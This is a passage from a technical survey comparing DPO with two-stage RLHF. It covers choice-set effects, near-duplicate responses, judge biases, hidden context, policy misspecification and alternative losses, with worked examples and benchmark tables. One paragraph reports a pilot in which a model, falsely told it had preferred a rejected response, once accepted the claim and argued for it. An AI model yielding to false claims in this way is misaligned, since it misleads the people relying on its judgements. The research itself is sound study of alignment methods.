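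In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured these effects in a commercial model that classifies text by giving each option a probability. They first offered it the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The average probability of the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas IIA predicts a fall to about 0.49. Adding a different label that resembled the wrong one raised the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one by 0.10. This is a similarity effect, since an attraction effect would have helped the wrong label. In a second model, which scores each option separately, the log-odds hardly moved. A judge model that scores responses one at a time, as for Apertus 1.5, should likewise produce labels free of choice-set effects. The task was classification, so the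 effects may differ in size for preference labels.

### Near-duplicate responses

The pool of responses from which developers draw pairs can affect the trained policy, even if annotators see only pairs. *IIA* has a second meaning in social choice theory, where it requires that a group's ranking of two options does not depend on a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF violates this condition. With two responses, the policy almost always gave the one that most people preferred. After the researchers added a third response to the data, the policy almost always gave the other of the original two. This can happen because the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which depends on every response in the pool.

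When an evaluation compares every language model with one fixed opponent, or anchor, the results also depend on the choice of anchor. Under a Bradley-Terry model, any anchor would give the same ranking with enough data. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that the correlation with human judgements differs by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. Noise could explain part of this difference, because an anchor that wins or loses nearly every comparison reveals little about the other models.

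Near-duplicates add little information to the pool but can change the fitted ranking. In the earlier A, B, C example with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, C overtook B in the fit when most comparisons involved A. Putting four near-identical versions of A in the pool has the same effect, even if developers compare all pairs equally often.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a language model's responses to a prompt often cluster around a few ideas and styles, which makes near-duplicate responses likely. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the usual Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust to near-duplicates. Adding a response arbitrarily close to an existing one can change the learned rewards by more than a negligible amount.

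Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by both responses' weights. The four versions of A would together have roughly the weight of one, and B would return to second place. They prove that this weighting makes the fit robust if each annotator's reward changes smoothly with the response. The DPO loss could use the same pair weights, because Proposition 4 holds for any weighting of the records. But developers would need a measure of distance that reflects what annotators care about, even when two responses differ by only one crucial word.

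In a case study by Procaccia and colleagues, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who placed different weights on food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on the original data and those about art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted version's average scores barely changed. The researchers do not say how common such duplicates are in practice.

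### Ranked-choice and Mallows objectives

Another possible remedy is to replace the Plackett-Luce model in the loss. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive direct losses from any choice model that depends only on the rewards of the responses on offer and is practical to fit by maximum likelihood. The losses can use either an annotator's favourite response or a ranking of their top few. One of the two models they test, the multinomial logit, is the same as the Plackett-Luce model, so it still assumes IIA.

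The Mallows-RMJ model starts from a central ranking of all responses. The probability of choosing a response is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of available responses ranked above it and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, measures how much people disagree. Suppose $\phi = 0.5$ and the central ranking is A, B, C. The odds of choosing A over C are 2 to 1 when only those two are available, but 4 to 1 when B is also available, so the model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

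This violation does not solve the problem of near-duplicates, because the model does not account for similarity between answers. For the two detailed answers and the short one, $\phi = 2/3$ matches the 60-40 split between D1 and S. If D1 and D2 rank above S, the model predicts that 21% of annotators choose S from all three. Plackett-Luce predicts 25%, and the true figure is 40%. Training with the Mallows-RMJ loss on the best-of-three choices also ranks S first. Nested logit, which Tang and Feng mention but do not test, would fit this example if the developer grouped the two detailed answers in advance.

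The experiments trained Llama 3 8B on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

| Training loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs implied by a top-two ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
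| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The best version beat DPO by 12.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 after length correction, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. On Gemma 2 9B, DPO had the higher length-corrected score, 58.0% against 55.6%. A reward model supplied the labels by scoring each response separately, so the data contained no choice-set effects for a better choice model to capture. The improvements must have another source, such as the use of more responses per prompt or a different weighting of the records.

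In *MallowsPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a related family of pairwise preference models to account for prompts on which people disagree more. One version of their loss multiplies the implicit reward gap by a factor $c(x)$ before applying the logistic function. The factor is small for prompts with high disagreement, which they estimate from how unpredictable the language model's next tokens are. These prompts therefore have less influence early in training, but at the optimum the learned gap equals the preference log-odds divided by $c(x)$, so a factor of 0.5 makes the gap twice as large as the one DPO would learn.

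GPT-4 preferred the two versions of MallowsPO to DPO in 51% to 58% of comparisons on dialogue data similar to the training data, and in 53% to 61% on other datasets. On Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose only from 42.6% to 43.1%. For any one prompt, both versions still make the preference probability an increasing function of a reward gap, so they cannot fit the A, B, C example above or any cycle.

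### Order, length and style

Suppose being shown first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being chosen. If developers always show a new model's response first, DPO adds this advantage to the reward for that model's responses. Randomising the order prevents that, but the pooled choices are then a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models. True reward gaps of 1 and 2 become gaps of 0.80 and 1.67 in the pooled log-odds. For responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a Bradley-Terry model would require the larger gap to be the sum of the two smaller ones, or 1.60, so it no longer fits exactly. If the records include the order, developers can add a term for position to the loss and leave it out of the reward, and the partition function still cancels.

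Length and style are properties of the response itself, so a reward $r(x,y)$ can represent a preference for long answers, and annotators with that preference need not violate the Bradley-Terry model. DPO will match their choices and produce longer answers, even if the developer wanted the annotators to judge only accuracy. A test of the Bradley-Terry model's fit would not detect this problem.

Model judges can have strong preferences of this kind. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which included apparent citations. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with apparent citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude and 47.2% for DeepSeek. If GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer in all other cases, DPO would learn a reward of 1.8 for the apparent citations alone. Extra length did not fully explain the effect, and the order of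 the answers also mattered.

A judge's preferences can also depend on whether it sees responses side by side or one at a time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* took responses that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge switched to the altered response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored responses separately. On pairs matched for how well they followed instructions, separate scores were tied 85% to 93% of the time, while judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A forced or nearly forced choice can thus turn an irrelevant difference into a preference, which DPO then treats as a difference in reward.

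The conversation around a judgement can also influence it, though perhaps rarely. In a pilot for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred the response it had just rejected. It detected the error for 99 of 100 pairs. For the other pair, where its original preference was weak, it accepted the false claim and argued for the response it had rejected.

### Circumstances that the prompt leaves out

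People also disagree about responses because they imagine different users. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65% and attributes the low agreement partly to missing context. In the paper's model, an annotator infers an intent from the prompt and then chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model for that intent.

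Suppose a prompt asks about a drug's side effects. A technical answer has a reward 3 higher than a plain one if the user is a doctor, and 1 lower otherwise. If annotators imagine a doctor 30% of the time, they choose the technical answer with probability $0.3\,\sigma(3) + 0.7\,\sigma(-1) = 0.47$. DPO learns a reward gap of −0.10, although the average gap is 0.2. Different types of annotator create the same mixture problem, but here knowing who labelled each record may not help, because one person can imagine a doctor for one prompt and a patient for the next.

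The problem disappears if the prompt states the context. With "I am a doctor" or "I am a patient" in $x$, each version of the prompt has its own reward gap, and a Bradley-Terry model fits both. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, DPO's policy gives the technical answer to 95% of doctors and 27% of patients. Both responses in a record share the same extended prompt, so the partition function still cancels. For training, the context can be recorded after the comparisons are collected, but the policy must also have it, or a good guess at it, when it answers users.

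Pitis and colleagues bound the error when a model has to guess. Let $z$ stand for the context, $\Delta_z$ for the true reward gap in that context and $p(z \mid x)$ for its probability given the prompt, with hats for the model's estimates. The error in the average gap is at most

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| + \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|.$$

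The first sum comes from errors in the preferences estimated for a known context, and the second from errors in the estimated probability of each context. If a model estimates both gaps in the drug example correctly but puts the share of doctors among users at half, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.8. The model's average gap is then 1.0 instead of 0.2, so the error of 0.8 equals the bound.

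To test whether models use stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 records in matched pairs. The records in each pair share a prompt and two responses, but their contexts reverse the preference. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, for example, one context favours nutritional and historical facts and the other favours the effect on the food industry. A reward model that ignores the context must get exactly half of these records right, whatever its size.

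They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model to take the context as an input. It predicted context-specific preferences better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on the datasets tested. Existing models also improved when given context but sometimes did not fully use it. The records are easier than real cases, because the researchers designed them to have a clear answer once the context is known. The researchers trained a reward model, so their experiments do not show how well a DPO policy would follow the same criteria.

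Specific criteria helped more than descriptions of a scenario, which helped more than a general profile of the user. But one profile can apply to many prompts, and Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful one from as few as 16 to 32 of a user's choices.

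## Where DPO and two-stage training give different policies

The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF in Proposition 4 holds only if the reward-model loss has a finite minimiser, the policy and the reward model are unrestricted, and both methods learn from the same comparisons. Real training breaks all three conditions. Most of the resulting differences can appear even when annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

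### When one response always wins

If annotators always prefer A to B, no finite reward gap minimises the loss. DPO's implicit reward gap can be infinite only if the policy never answers B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this is true for every positive $\beta$. If training runs to the end, a developer who raises $\beta$ from 0.1 to 100 to keep the policy near a 50-50 reference still gets a policy that always answers A.

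A response can have a perfect record even when annotators disagree. If annotators prefer A 80% of the time and a developer collects three judgements, all three will favour A about half of the time. With only one judgement per pair, one of the two responses always has a perfect record. The DPO loss treats a single person's vote the same as a preference that everyone shares, and in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing the two.

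Two-stage RLHF has the same problem in theory, because its reward model minimises the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit. Suppose regularisation limits the reward gap to 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance that A wins. With a 50-50 reference policy, reinforcement learning then gives a policy that answers A with probability 0.95 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.57 at $\beta = 10$. Because the reward gap is finite, the KL penalty can again keep the policy close to the reference.

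Two-stage training gives this protection only because the reward model stops short of the minimum of the loss. A DPO run that stopped at an implicit reward gap of 3 would give the same two policies. The developer would have to arrange this deliberately, for example by stopping training early, whereas an underfitted reward model provides the protection by default.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses. In one dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy always chose A at every $\beta$ they tried. The policy trained with IPO, their alternative loss, stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

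They also report the opposite failure, in which DPO drives a response's probability to zero if it never wins. This is probably more common, since a response that appears in only one or two records can easily lose every comparison. However, the dataset they describe cannot produce this result. It contains one win for A over B and one for B over A, but no record includes C, so neither loss gives any reason to change C's probability. If A and B had also each beaten C once, DPO would have behaved as they say.

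### When the policy cannot express the reward

The policy class is the set of policies that a model can represent by varying its parameters. Each policy has an implicit reward, and DPO can choose only among these rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the KL projection of the true reward onto this set, weighted by the comparison distribution. If the true reward is outside the set, DPO is misspecified even if the annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model.

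Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a policy class with one parameter:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

The reference policy has $\theta = 0$. The implicit reward of $y_1$ exceeds that of $y_3$ by $\beta\theta$, and the implicit reward of $y_3$ exceeds that of $y_2$ by the same amount. The implicit reward of a policy in this class therefore cannot rank $y_1$ above $y_3$ without also ranking $y_3$ above $y_2$, even though $y_2$ is the best of the three.

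The pairs that annotators compare determine which of these facts DPO learns. Suppose 90% of comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$, each of the other two pairs accounts for 5%, and $\beta = 1$. Minimising the exact loss then gives $\theta = 0.60$. The table compares this policy with the alternatives.

| Policy | $\theta$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
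| DPO, 90% of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With the lopsided comparisons, DPO halves the probability of the best response, makes the second-best response the most likely, and lowers the average reward below the reference policy's. The calculation uses exact preference probabilities and an exact minimum, so neither more data nor a better optimiser would help. Poor coverage doesn't cause the failure either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third and annotators compare every pair.

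Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model doesn't depend on $\theta$. The reward model learns all three rewards, and reinforcement learning then finds the best $\theta$ for them. If the reward model is accurate, the resulting policy's average reward cannot fall below the reference policy's, because the reference policy has no KL penalty and any policy that scores higher on the penalised objective must have a higher average reward.

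The example needs quite an extreme dataset. DPO moves in the wrong direction only when more than about 65% of comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$, assuming annotators compare the other two pairs equally often. Drawing both responses from the uniform reference policy would give each pair an equal share. DPO would then improve on the reference policy, though by less than half as much as two-stage RLHF. The advantage of two-stage RLHF also depends on a more flexible reward model. A reward model with the same single parameter would learn the same gaps as DPO, and reinforcement learning on it would produce DPO's policy.

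### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, relies on the fact that a restricted policy class makes some differences between rewards irrelevant. When $\beta$ is large, the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, and the best parameter in the example is approximately $\theta = (r_1 - r_2)/(2\beta)$. Changing the reward of $y_3$, or adding the same amount to the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, does not affect this value.

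AuxDPO adds an adjustment $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response in the DPO loss and learns it together with the policy. It allows only adjustments that would not change the best policy in the class, which near the reference policy means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference policy's parameters.

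In the example, this condition requires equal adjustments for $y_1$ and $y_2$. Setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$ and raising both by 1.5 relative to $y_3$ reproduces all the true reward gaps. The fit is exact, so it no longer depends on how often annotators compare each pair.

The guarantee holds only for large $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.050$ in the example and two-stage RLHF gives $-0.053$. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives $-0.50$, half the two-stage value. Developers often use $\beta = 0.1$, so the theory is a weak guide to how AuxDPO behaves in ordinary training.

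In a language model, AuxDPO learns one adjustment for each response in the dataset and adds a penalty for breaking the condition above. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. In nearly every comparison, AuxDPO also beat IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the preferred response's probability.

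These gains are large, but it is hard to tell whether they come from fixing misspecification. The main comparisons do not include two-stage RLHF, which AuxDPO is supposed to imitate. Each record's adjustment can also help fit its label, which might reduce overfitting to noisy labels whatever the policy class can express.

### When the reward model is the weaker part

A reward model can also be too restricted. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data from annotators who follow a Bradley-Terry model. They score a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

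| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Either one, but equal if both can express the same reward gaps |

For example, suppose a correct proof has a reward of 2 and a flawed one has a reward of 0. The policy can distinguish them, but a small reward model gives them the same score. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces each 50% of the time, two-stage RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO learns the reward gap of 2 directly, so its policy produces the correct proof 88% of the time.

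This situation is plausible because developers do use reward models much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also suggest that DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because PPO's reward model, built from the small language model GPT-2 Large, was weak.

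Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of equal size, though, because it has a harder function to learn. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it also has to account for how the reference policy would continue from each token. Suppose the reference policy starts every response with one of two words, each half the time. After the first word, 10% of its answers are excellent, with a reward of 2, and the rest are useless, with a reward of 0. After the second word, all its answers are decent, with a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy starts with the first word only 38% of the time, even though the best answer begins with it, because the reference policy rarely continues from that word to the best answer.

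The harder target can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses and $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token. Reward-model training can use this sparsity, so its squared error in reward gaps is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's target mixes the reward with the reference policy, which removes the sparsity, so its error is at least of order $d/n$.

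The paper concludes that DPO is less data-efficient than two-stage training, but its bounds support this only when the number of comparisons $n$ is below about $d^2/(k \log d)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number that matter. DPO's bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so the two bounds cross at that point, and beyond it they no longer show which method is better. With 4,096 features, 10 of which matter, the crossing is at about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

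Small-scale experiments by Shi and colleagues agree with the theory. They used GPT-2 Large as the policy and an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward, and compared RLHF with a version of DPO that keeps collecting new comparisons. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better with a weak policy and an accurate reward model, while DPO did better with a full policy and a weak reward model. When both were weakened, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

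In another experiment, they trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. The same effect may help explain the 22-point accuracy gap between explicit and implicit rewards in Shirali and colleagues' experiment.

### Responses that nobody compared

Every real dataset leaves some responses uncompared, as in the earlier example, because a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the DPO loss never has a unique minimiser in this case.

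Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, $\beta = 1$, and annotators compare only A with B, preferring A 73% of the time. Any policy that makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B then minimises the DPO loss. If C's true reward is 3 lower than B's, the optimal policy is (0.721, 0.265, 0.013). But (0.073, 0.027, 0.900) has the same loss, although it produces C, the worst response, 90% of the time.

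The reward model in two-stage RLHF shares this flaw, though Hong and colleagues present it as a flaw in DPO. The methods differ in how they generalise to C: a reward model does so from the text of A and B, while a DPO policy does so through the incidental effect of its parameter updates on C's probability. Neither is certain to be right, and the two can easily disagree.

Hong and colleagues found signs of the problem after DPO training. They paired prompts with responses written for other prompts, which people would almost never prefer. The implicit reward for these mismatched responses was not much lower than for ordinary rejected responses.

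One proposal replaces the Bradley-Terry model with an energy-based model, in which the probability that people would prefer a response to every other possible response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Maximum likelihood then has a unique solution, because matching these probabilities for all responses determines the difference in reward between any two of them. At this solution, the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as required for the RLHF optimum.

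Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so their practical loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), uses a few. For each record, it compares the preferred response with the rejected one and with some mismatched responses $y_j$ from other prompts:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_l)} + \sum_j e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Without the mismatched responses, this is the DPO loss.

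The uniqueness result doesn't carry over to this loss on a finite dataset. The loss still doesn't constrain a response that appears in none of its terms. A mismatched response never wins, so the loss keeps falling as that response's implicit reward decreases, and no finite value of that reward minimises the loss. The energy-based model also doesn't protect against a wrong preference model. It describes a choice from all responses by the Plackett-Luce rule, so it still assumes a single reward and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

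Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The table gives its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and its scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades.

| Loss | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 2 | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| Plackett-Luce version of DPO | 4 | 16.0% | 7.57 |
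| EPA | 4 | 22.0% | 7.58 |

In theory, more negatives should give a better approximation, but the results do not consistently show this. With two responses per prompt, raising the number of mismatched responses from two to six lowered the AlpacaEval score from 19.2% to 16.6%, below DPO's score. Adding a constant margin to the DPO loss raised its score to 22.3%, only 0.7 points below EPA with a margin (23.0%). EPA also needs more memory and computation. The mismatched responses do seem useful, but perhaps mainly for stopping DPO from making irrelevant text more likely.

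### When each method sees different comparisons

Online DPO trains in rounds, each time on newly labelled pairs from the current policy. This can change the fitted rewards from round to round if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong or if the policy class cannot express the annotators' rewards.

In the earlier cycle, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. Suppose the reference policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and $\beta = 0.1$. The developer draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, discards identical pairs and old data, and keeps the original reference policy.

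In the first round, A is the most common opponent. A loses to C and beats B, so the fitted rewards of A, B and C are 0, −0.31 and 0.31, and the new policy answers C 91% of the time. Most comparisons in the second round therefore involve C, which loses to B, so the policy switches almost entirely to B. It switches to A in the third round and back to C in the fourth. With exact preference probabilities, this cycle continues forever, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

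Two-stage RLHF also samples from the current policy during reinforcement learning, but a frozen reward model scores those samples. If that model is trained on the first round's comparisons, the rewards stay at 0, −0.31 and 0.31, and the policy settles at producing C 91% of the time. This policy is stable but not better, since annotators prefer B to C 80% of the time. If the developer retrained the reward model on new comparisons after each round, two-stage RLHF would rotate as DPO does. Online DPO would have a fixed target if a frozen reward model supplied Bradley-Terry labels and the policy class could express that model's rewards.

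Drawing new pairs from the current policy changes DPO's target, which can also improve the result. In the one-parameter example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, lopsided comparisons led DPO to $\theta = 0.60$. Drawing the next round of pairs from that policy gives $\theta = -0.16$, which already favours the best response. Further rounds bring the policy to $\theta = -0.87$, with an average reward of 2.36. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward still does slightly better, at 2.42.

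Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy class is too restricted, online DPO can remain worse than two-stage RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. They also show that when the reward model and the policy have the same restrictions, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF, because it fits the reward on the responses that the policy currently generates.

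### The condition that Yang and colleagues add

As noted earlier, Yang and colleagues make the equivalence conditional on an RLHF-optimal policy that favours each preferred response over the rejected one. With $\Delta$ for the true reward gap, their condition is

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

for every record. It fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to compensate.

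In an appendix, they accept that the DPO derivation holds algebraically without this condition, but claim that the two methods have different optima. They say that the DPO loss always falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so its optimum is an infinite log ratio, whereas the RLHF optimum is finite and may favour the rejected response.

This argument treats every label as certain. If annotators sometimes choose each response, the optimum is finite and, by Proposition 4, the same for both methods whether or not the condition holds. If they always choose the same response, the optimum is infinite for both. DPO on certain labels would differ from RLHF on a finite true reward even where the condition holds. With a 50-50 reference policy, $\beta = 1$ and a true reward gap of 1, DPO would always give the better response, while RLHF would give it 73% of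 the time. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equivalence.

It does say something about the goal. A developer may want a policy that favours the preferred response outright, and neither method promises this. Chen, Malladi and colleagues give the relevant formula for annotators who prefer $y_w$ with probability $p$. The optimal policy for both methods satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

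It is uncertain how often the optimal policy favours the wrong response, because this depends on how strong people's preferences are. Yang and colleagues find that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B and $\beta = 0.1$. But the average reward gap in their calculation is only 0.02. With a gap that small, annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry model would choose the better response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the typical gap were 1 and the reference policy's log ratios were roughly normally distributed, the condition would still fail for about 37% of pairs.

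Chen, Malladi and colleagues are much more optimistic. For four open models on one dataset, they calculate the share of pairs that a perfectly trained policy would rank correctly, with median estimates of 93% to 99% across values of $\beta$. These estimates may be too high, because the formula treats a unanimous vote as an infinitely strong preference, even if only a few people voted. The actual models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, so much of the shortfall seems to come from training rather than the optimum.

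One cause is that DPO's updates weaken before it corrects a badly wrong ranking. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reference policy's log ratios between preferred and rejected responses have a standard deviation of 47. If a pair's log ratio starts at −47 and $\beta = 0.1$, its weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the DPO optimum makes the preferred response as likely as the rejected one only if annotators choose it about 99% of the time.

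Giving the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one is also a questionable goal for long text. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities. If each added token has a probability of 0.5, adding 100 tokens lowers the log-probability by about 69. A good policy could spread its probability over many excellent long answers, each less likely than one short, mediocre answer.

To enforce the goal, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for raising the log ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin subtracted from the implicit reward gap:

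$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus. The reciprocal of a long response's probability is astronomically large, so any usable implementation has to rescale this term.

In the earlier example, where the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.2 and $\Delta = \beta = 1$, the RLHF-optimal policy gives it 0.405. CPO with $\gamma = 0.062$ raises this to 0.5. The original KL-penalised objective falls from 0.295 to 0.277, so CPO departs from the RLHF optimum by design rather than restoring equivalence with it.

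On Llama 3 8B, CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 28.9%. Their length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.6% and 25.1%. The difference was larger with a poor reference policy. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference policy on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining records with their correct labels. CPO's length-corrected scores were between 24.3% and 27.6%, and DPO's were between 15.5% and 17.2%. These results suggest that a margin helps DPO recover from a poor reference policy. They do not show that DPO and two-stage RLHF give different policies, because the researchers did not run two-stage RLHF from the same reference policies.

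## Direct objectives that do not assume Bradley-Terry

AuxDPO, EPA and CPO change the DPO loss but still derive preferences from a reward. Other methods use preference probabilities to define the goal, which is a policy whose responses people prefer to some alternative. This goal makes sense for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

### The ΨPO objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a family of such goals called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Let $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the true preference probability, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the opposing response, normally the one that generated the comparison data. The developer chooses a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ and maximises

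$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a fixed prompt, the first term is the policy's average of the score $g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))]$. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as the second stage of RLHF with $g$ in place of the reward, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g/\beta}$.

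The function $\Psi$ sets the value of each improvement in win probability $q$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, raising a win probability from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth as much as raising one from 0.50 to 0.67. If $\Psi(q) = q$, the second improvement is worth 17 times as much as the first.

Proposition 1 in the same paper connects ΨPO to DPO. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds. Then

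$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[r(y) - r(y')] = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[r(y')].$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it does not affect the optimal policy. ΨPO, two-stage RLHF and DPO then have the same optimum, whatever $\mu$ is. Unlike Proposition 4, this result depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. It does not mean that DPO maximises average log-odds in general.

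### Three scores from the same preferences

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B with probability 0.7, A to C with probability 0.7, and B to C with probability 0.99. A beats both other responses, but no Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences. Suppose also that developers draw both responses in each pair uniformly, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 1$.

| Score | A | B | C | Resulting policy (A, B, C) |
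|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit (DPO and two-stage RLHF) | 0.65 | 0.48 | −1.13 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 |
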